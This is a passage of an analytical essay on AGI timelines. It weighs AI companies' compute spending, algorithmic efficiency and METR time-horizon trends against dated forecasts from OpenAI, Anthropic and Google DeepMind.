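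His point about productivity is more relevant, but it is weak evidence against fast progress in AI. If all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers were American and produced extra output worth twice what they paid, that output would add about 0.7% to a US economy of a little over $30 trillion, at the third quarter's rate. A gain of that size, spread over several years, would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the data. By the same arithmetic, if revenue triples two more times and productivity still hasn't moved, it will be much harder to argue that AI is doing a lot of valuable work.

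### Who pays for the computing power

In 2025, Anthropic depended heavily on investors to pay for computing. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure that year, three times as much as in 2024. Revenue covered only 63% of that. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue was 1.72 times compute and infrastructure spending, the research firm Sacra calculates. That spending had also grown more than fourfold, from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026.

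Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It attributes the loss mainly to $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations and $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The short-notice computing was about half of the quarter's compute bill, which suggests that Anthropic had not reserved enough capacity for its growth and was limited more by a shortage of chips than by a shortage of customers.

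OpenAI's finances are weaker than Anthropic's. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's adjusted losses widened even as quarterly revenue reached $10 billion, and that the *Wall Street Journal* judged the company "far off from profitability". The Decoder reports that the two companies together use more than $30 billion in cash a year, mostly on training. Very little of that can come from Anthropic's operations, which brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026.

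Investors are still willing to cover the gap. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That would pay for about two years of computing at the third quarter's rate, but would run out much sooner if spending keeps growing.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion in all, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, over roughly two decades. Even that would not support the recent trend for long. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. If A is today's yearly spending, total spending over the next T years is:

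total = A × (4^T − 1) / ln 4

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so A is about $39 billion. Setting the total to $895 billion gives a T of about 2.5 years. The money meant to last two decades would run out in early 2029, when Anthropic would be spending about $1.3 trillion a year. It would then need revenue of more than $2 trillion a year to keep the third quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs. Spending can probably quadruple annually for another year or two, but it seems unlikely to keep that pace until 2030 unless AI is already transforming the economy.

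Long contracts also make a slump more dangerous. In an earlier draft of the filing, Anthropic listed at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners over a decade. For about 80% of that, it either can't cancel or must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would keep receiving chips for a while but might not be able to order more.

### Whether training compute can keep growing until 2030

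In making Google DeepMind's case for planning around 2030, Shah and colleagues assume that computing power can keep growing at its historical rate until then. The best-known study of this question is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. The computing used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the largest training run that each possible limit would allow by 2030. They found that electric power would be the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, followed by the supply of chips, at about 9 × 10²⁹. The power limit would allow a run roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

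A 2024 analysis concluded that fourfold growth could physically continue to the end of the decade if developers were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. That was a bold assumption at the time. Anthropic's commitments alone now exceed that amount, though they also have to cover experiments and serving customers. Finance now looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2024, at least until about 2028.

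However, developers may not have been using the room they had for larger training runs. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in a December 2026 post that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Growing fourfold a year from there, training compute would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations by March 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a thirteenth of that, and at most five times as much as GPT-4.

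Better methods must have made up the difference. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so that each year a developer can reach the same capability with a sixth of the computing power. Over three years, this compounds to a gain of about 216 times. On these numbers, algorithms account for more than three quarters of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, from GPT-4 to a Claude model trained with 10²⁶ operations. That fits Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. If outsiders overestimated the computing power used for recent models more than that used for older ones, the true rate is faster than sixfold.

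Outsiders can't check Kaplan's statement, which covers most Claude models but not all, and other developers may train much larger models. A count of the operations used to train a model also leaves out those used in the many experiments that came before it. Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Some forecasters date AGI by estimating how many operations it would take to train and then asking when a training run will be that large. Kaplan's figures weaken this method, because outsiders had the size of the runs wrong and capability rose quickly without the expected growth in them. A better approach multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. The formula for revenue then gives the time that effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold:

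| Training compute per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 24-fold | 2.2 |
| 1.7-fold (GPT-4 to 10²⁶ operations) | 6-fold | 10-fold | 3.0 |
| No growth | 6-fold | 6-fold | 3.9 |
| 4-fold | No growth | 4-fold | 5.0 |

If training runs stopped growing, a thousandfold gain would take less than two years longer than on the old trend. Most compute-based forecasts would suggest a much longer delay. However, the table treats growth in training runs and algorithmic progress as independent. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a shortage of chips or money would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

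## What each date needs the trends to do

Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI would take, so a thousandfold gain doesn't point to a year on its own. Anyone who goes from the trends to a date is relying on several assumptions, and some have much better support than others. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, face a similar problem with the claim that companies will use AI agents to build software they now buy. They split the claim into links that can fail separately. The argument from current trends to AGI before 2030 splits into six premises:

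1. Growth: time horizons keep doubling at something like the recent rate.
2. Carry-over: gains on test tasks also appear in real work.
3. Reliability: agents succeed often enough for people to hand work over to them.
4. Judgment: models improve at tasks without clear, fast feedback.
5. Inputs: money and computing power, or research by AI itself, sustain the pace.
6. Breadth: skill in software and research extends to the range of work in the AGI definition.

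AGI needs all six. A narrower milestone, such as an automated AI researcher, can do without some of them.

### Growth and carry-over

AI Futures Project has called METR's task set "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer. But it may still be a poor measure of performance on long tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set. The recent growth may also have a temporary cause. Developers got large gains by raising reinforcement learning from a small share of training compute to a large one. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute, it can grow only as fast as total training compute does, and the doubling time might return to the seven months that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found for the years since 2019.

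When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its larger set of tasks in January, the results generally fell within the old confidence intervals. Growth could slow considerably and still be fast enough for some of the dates. At seven months per doubling, a 40-hour horizon would still reach a working month (167 hours) in February 2028.

Horizons may not have to grow much further, either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra points out that people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can divide a month-long project and nearly always should divide one that takes several years. Agents that consistently managed 80-hour tasks, one doubling from 40, might then make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others working on the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough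 might itself take someone two months. Even then, the agents would need a horizon of about 333 hours, three doublings from 40, rather than the 1,000 hours of the whole project.

It is less certain that gains on METR's tasks carry over to real work than that the gains themselves will continue. Naam argues that evaluators choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out the messiness of real work. If the gap between agents' horizons on METR's tasks and their horizons at work stays the same size, it only delays the dates. For example, if horizons at work are a twentieth of those on METR's tasks, they are 4.3 doublings behind, or about 16 months at the latest rate. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes, METR's chart is a poor guide to any date.

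Separate evidence from the software market is mixed. Malo and colleagues found that agents' abilities and the amount of new public software both rose sharply from early 2025, while purchased software's share of US investment still grew. But 32% of respondents to an organizational survey said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Nobody has measured how much spending this displaced. Some of the gain in agents' abilities has clearly reached real work, after a delay.

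OpenAI's researchers seem to find their agents useful outside tests. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 of the company's staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, but people who had found agents useless in their jobs would be unlikely to offer that much.

### Reliability and judgment

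Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to expect slow progress on reliability. Suppose that a task takes T tokens of output and that a model's chance of going wrong on each token is about equal to L, the part of its pretraining loss that better training can remove. When errors are rare, the chance of failing the task, ε, is roughly L times T. Scaling laws relate L to effective training compute, C:

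ε ≈ L × T, where L = A × C^(−α)

A and α are constants. Halving ε requires halving L, which takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about 90 times as much with the exponent from a 2022 study. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, each halving takes 17 months, and cutting an agent's failure rate from 20% to 1% takes about six years.

Agents have improved much faster than this formula implies. Their horizons have lately doubled every 3.6 months. If an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a task, each doubling halves its failure rate on short tasks. Reinforcement learning and better tools presumably account for most of the difference, because the formula covers only pretraining.

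METR expects horizons at higher reliability to keep pace with the 50% horizon. The 50% and 80% horizons on its tasks have grown at very similar rates, so it thinks the 99% horizon probably has too, although measuring that would take many more very short tasks. OpenAI's in-house results don't fit. In rough estimates from its published success rates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months in 2026, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

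How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how hard its mistakes are to find. An agent that fails nine times in ten is useful to a mathematician whose proof checker can identify the correct attempt, but a payroll office would stop using it. Even in mathematics, informal write-ups need careful review. On 7 October, a day after releasing a large set of AI results, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI.

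Judgment is even harder to project. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and math, but Newsroom America notes that developers struggle to apply it where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A bad research direction, for example, may look fine for a year. OpenAI said in September that its staff still decided what to research, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate as agents take over the rest.

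Some judgment may improve along with general ability, without special training. When OpenAI's researchers were asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they gave the coding agent some of the credit for GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that people would stay better at coming up with ideas. A company can also make some judgment tasks verifiable by running many small experiments and keeping the directions that work, though this uses a lot of chips and works badly for ideas that help only at large scale. These are reasons to think that judgment can improve, but they don't provide the rate of improvement needed to extrapolate to a year.

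### Inputs and breadth

The inputs premise is the only one of the six that can come true in two ways. Developers could keep quadrupling their spending on computing, though probably not beyond about 2028 unless AI is already transforming the economy. If spending slows, AI's own contribution to research might make up for it. This second route also depends on spending, because agents and their experiments need chips, and a company short of chips would have to choose between more agents and more experiments. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 per researcher.

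However, spending doesn't have to keep growing at its current rate until 2030, because better algorithms could make up for much of a shortfall.

A deliberate slowdown could also make this premise false, but a narrow one may have little effect. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to them in the reinforcement learning work the company tracked fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. A limit on one model therefore delays that model, but it would have to cover the substitutes too to slow the company much.

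The AGI dates differ most from OpenAI's target for an AI researcher in the breadth of work they require. METR expects time horizons across economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some field is a hundredth of the horizon in software, or 24 minutes against 40 hours, that field is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach today's software level in late 2028 at the most recent doubling rate, and in October 2030 at seven months per doubling. A field with a horizon a thousandth as long as software's would get there in late 2029 at the earliest.

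METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined, so they seem to be behind but improving. This supports a pre-2030 date more if AGI means doing most work than if it means doing all of it, because the slowest required field sets the date. The argument also assumes that the missing skills will improve as time horizons lengthen. If an agent can't remember in its third week what a colleague told it in the first, fixing that may take a new method.

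### Why the starting point matters more than the slope

If a horizon starts at h and doubles every d months, the time it takes to reach a goal of g is:

months = d × log₂(g / h)

From 40 hours, a working month is 2.1 doublings away and a working year (2,000 hours) is 5.6. The horizon would therefore reach a working year in about 20 months at the latest rate and about 40 months at the slower one. These results start from METR's tasks and a 50% success rate, which aren't the conditions under which a laboratory hands over its research to AI. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents on the company's own work. The table compares three starting points, counting from the start of December 2026.

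| Starting horizon | Goal | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50%) | Working month | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| | Working year | 5.6 | August 2028 | March 2030 |
| 2 h 13 min (OpenAI's work, 50%) | 40 hours | 4.2 | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| | Working month | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| | Working year | 9.8 | November 2029 | August 2032 |
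| 12 minutes (OpenAI's work, 80%) | 40 hours | 7.6 | March 2029 | May 2031 |
| | Working month | 9.7 | October 2029 | July 2032 |
| | Working year | 13.3 | November 2030 | September 2034 |

With METR's starting point, the slower doubling time delays the working-month horizon by seven months, from July 2027 to February 2028. Keeping the faster doubling time but starting from 12 minutes delays the July 2027 date by 27 months. The two starting points differ by a factor of 200, while the doubling times in dispute, four months and seven, differ by a factor of less than two. The doubling time also matters more from a low start, because each extra month of doubling time delays the date by two months when the goal is two doublings away and by nearly ten when it is 9.7 doublings away.

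The factor of 200 has two parts. Going from METR's tasks to OpenAI's everyday work, at the same 50% success rate, accounts for 4.2 doublings. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% accounts for the other 3.5. Full carry-over of performance from METR's tasks to everyday work would therefore close about half of the gap, measured in doublings, and the rest would have to come from better reliability.

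To manage 40-hour tasks at OpenAI with 80% reliability by the end of March 2028, agents would have to double their horizon every 2.1 months. By the end of 2029, one doubling every 4.8 months would do. Both figures depend on the 12 minutes, which are uncertain. The rough fit to OpenAI's October success rates gave about 16 minutes instead, and there are reasons to think that both numbers are too low:

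| Starting 80% horizon | Doublings to 40 hours | Needed for March 2028 | Needed for the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes (from Naam's ratio) | 7.6 | every 2.1 months | every 4.8 months |
| 16 minutes (from OpenAI's success rates) | 7.2 | every 2.2 months | every 5.1 months |
| 30 minutes (if the shortest tasks are equally hard) | 6.3 | every 2.5 months | every 5.9 months |
| 96 minutes (if 15% of tasks are impossible) | 4.6 | every 3.4 months | every 8.0 months |

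The 30-minute row comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks. If OpenAI's tasks behave the same way, a small improvement would take agents from 12 minutes to 30, and the hard doublings would start at 30 minutes. The last row assumes that researchers sometimes delegate work that nobody could finish. If such work made up 15% of what they delegate, an invented figure, the pace needed for March 2028 would fall almost to the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Knowing the true share would help more in judging OpenAI's 2028 target than another year of METR's measurements.

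### The verdicts

| Date | Premises it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research intern by September 2026 | Growth, some carry-over | Met, as OpenAI defined it |
| Anthropic: powerful AI expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | All six, almost at once | Behind |
| Anthropic: powerful AI possible from late 2026 or 2027 | A fair chance of all six | Untestable |
| OpenAI: supervised AI researcher by March 2028 | Growth and inputs, with some carry-over and reliability | On pace |
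| OpenAI: fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 | All except breadth | Behind |
| Anthropic: powerful AI by January 2029 | All six | On pace only at the latest rate |
| Hassabis: AGI by October 2029 | All six, and learning unfamiliar jobs | Untestable so far |
| Google DeepMind: AGI plausible by 2030 | A fair chance of all six | On pace |

Anthropic's forecast for late 2026 or early 2027 has about four months left, if "early" lasts until the end of March. Its definition requires AI to do work that takes hours, days or weeks. At the latest rate of growth, METR's time horizon would be about 86 hours by then, so the best models arguably meet this requirement in software. The definition also requires ability at the level of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines. AI has reached something like that level in mathematics, but no model in Epoch AI's trials met the standard for an ordinary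 employee, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Anthropic may have better models that it hasn't released, but even if they were two doublings, or seven months, ahead, they would still fall well short of the definition in fields where AI is far behind its level in software.

Anthropic's more cautious statement, that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027, would be wrong only if such AI arrived earlier. Its claim about the current US administration is easier to judge because that term ends in January 2029. At the latest rate, a field a hundred times behind software would reach today's software level, 40-hour tasks, nearly two months before that date. At seven months per doubling, it would get there nearly two years after it. Even reaching that level in time would not show that AI matched a Nobel Prize winner in the field. For the forecast to be right,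 the fast trend must hold and AI's judgment must improve at a rate that nobody has measured.

OpenAI's March 2028 target gets two verdicts because the company has described it in two ways. In September, OpenAI described a system that does research "under human supervision". People could still choose the research directions and check the results, so the system would need little judgment of its own and would not need to work outside AI research. Even if METR's time horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach a working month before the deadline. OpenAI could then point to agents that succeed about half the time at well-specified research tasks a month long, and few people could say it had clearly missed the target. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress".

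A year earlier, the company's chief scientist had described a fully autonomous researcher that runs its own projects. This version needs both reliability and judgment, because nobody would be there to catch a bad plan in the first week. The dependable in-house horizon would have to double every 2.1 months on Naam's figures, or every 3.4 months with the allowance for impossible tasks. The 3.4-month pace is close enough to the recent rate that better data could change "behind" to "on pace", though the judgment premise would still be open. OpenAI also says that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and would slow down or stop if it couldn't make a system safe enough, so a missed target might reflect caution.

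Hassabis's window closes in October 2029. His definition of AGI includes the full range of human cognitive abilities, but no published trend measures how well a model learns an unfamiliar job over several weeks, so we can't tell whether that ability is on pace. Legg's definition is less demanding, but his forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 is compatible with almost any evidence unless AGI clearly arrives or progress clearly stops.

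### What a planning premise needs

Google DeepMind claimed only that AGI by 2030 is plausible. Suppose each of the six premises has a 75% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.75⁶, or about 18%. Expecting AGI by that date requires a total above 50%, which takes an average of about 89% per premise. Deciding to prepare requires much less. If preparing would prevent a loss a hundred times its cost, as in the earlier example, any probability above 1% is enough, so even a 50% chance per premise (1.6% overall) would justify it.

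The 75% is only an illustration, and a long list of premises can make almost anything look unlikely. People tend to judge each step on its own and forget that success at one makes the next more likely. For example, if agents become reliable at real work, customers will pay more for them, which will help fund the inputs. Good automated researchers might also find out how to train judgment.

By this standard, Google DeepMind's premise has become more plausible since April 2025. To reach dependable 40-hour work by the end of 2029 from the lowest starting point, time horizons must double every 4.8 months. METR's horizons have been doubling faster than that, and OpenAI's 50% horizon on its own work has been doubling at about that rate. AI could still fall short on breadth or judgment, but it hasn't done so clearly enough for a safety team to ignore the possibility of AGI by 2030.

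### Whether any date needs recursive self-improvement

A date requires progress to speed up further only if it needs a faster pace than developers can sustain anyway. To reach a working month on METR's tasks by the end of March 2028, task length must double every 7.8 months, so even the long-run trend would be enough. Dependable 40-hour work at OpenAI by the end of 2029 requires a doubling every 4.8 months, and a dependable working month requires one every 3.8 months. The latest rate is just fast enough for both.

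A return to seven-month doubling times would be too slow for the 2029 goals. Progress would have to be about 1.4 times as fast as that trend to reach dependable 40-hour work by the end of 2029, and about 1.8 times as fast to reach a dependable working month. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without runaway acceleration, which would be enough if the automation came early. But developers get that speedup only after they have built an automated researcher, so it could help them meet a 2029 date but couldn't help them build the automated researcher itself by March 2028.

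The autonomous version of OpenAI's target is the hardest to meet. From a 12-minute start, it needs progress 1.7 times as fast as the latest rate, beginning now. A single advance in reliability could provide that speedup, much as reinforcement learning gave reasoning models a jump in 2024, so the target doesn't strictly require a loop in which every gain speeds up the next.

The latest rate probably already includes some help from AI. METR judged, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance was the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress. Extending the current trend to 2029 therefore assumes that AI keeps helping researchers at least as much as it does now, but not that the help keeps growing. If the help does keep growing, the dates in the 3.6-month column are too late. If growing demands for chips or human judgment cancel out the help, the seven-month column is the better guide.
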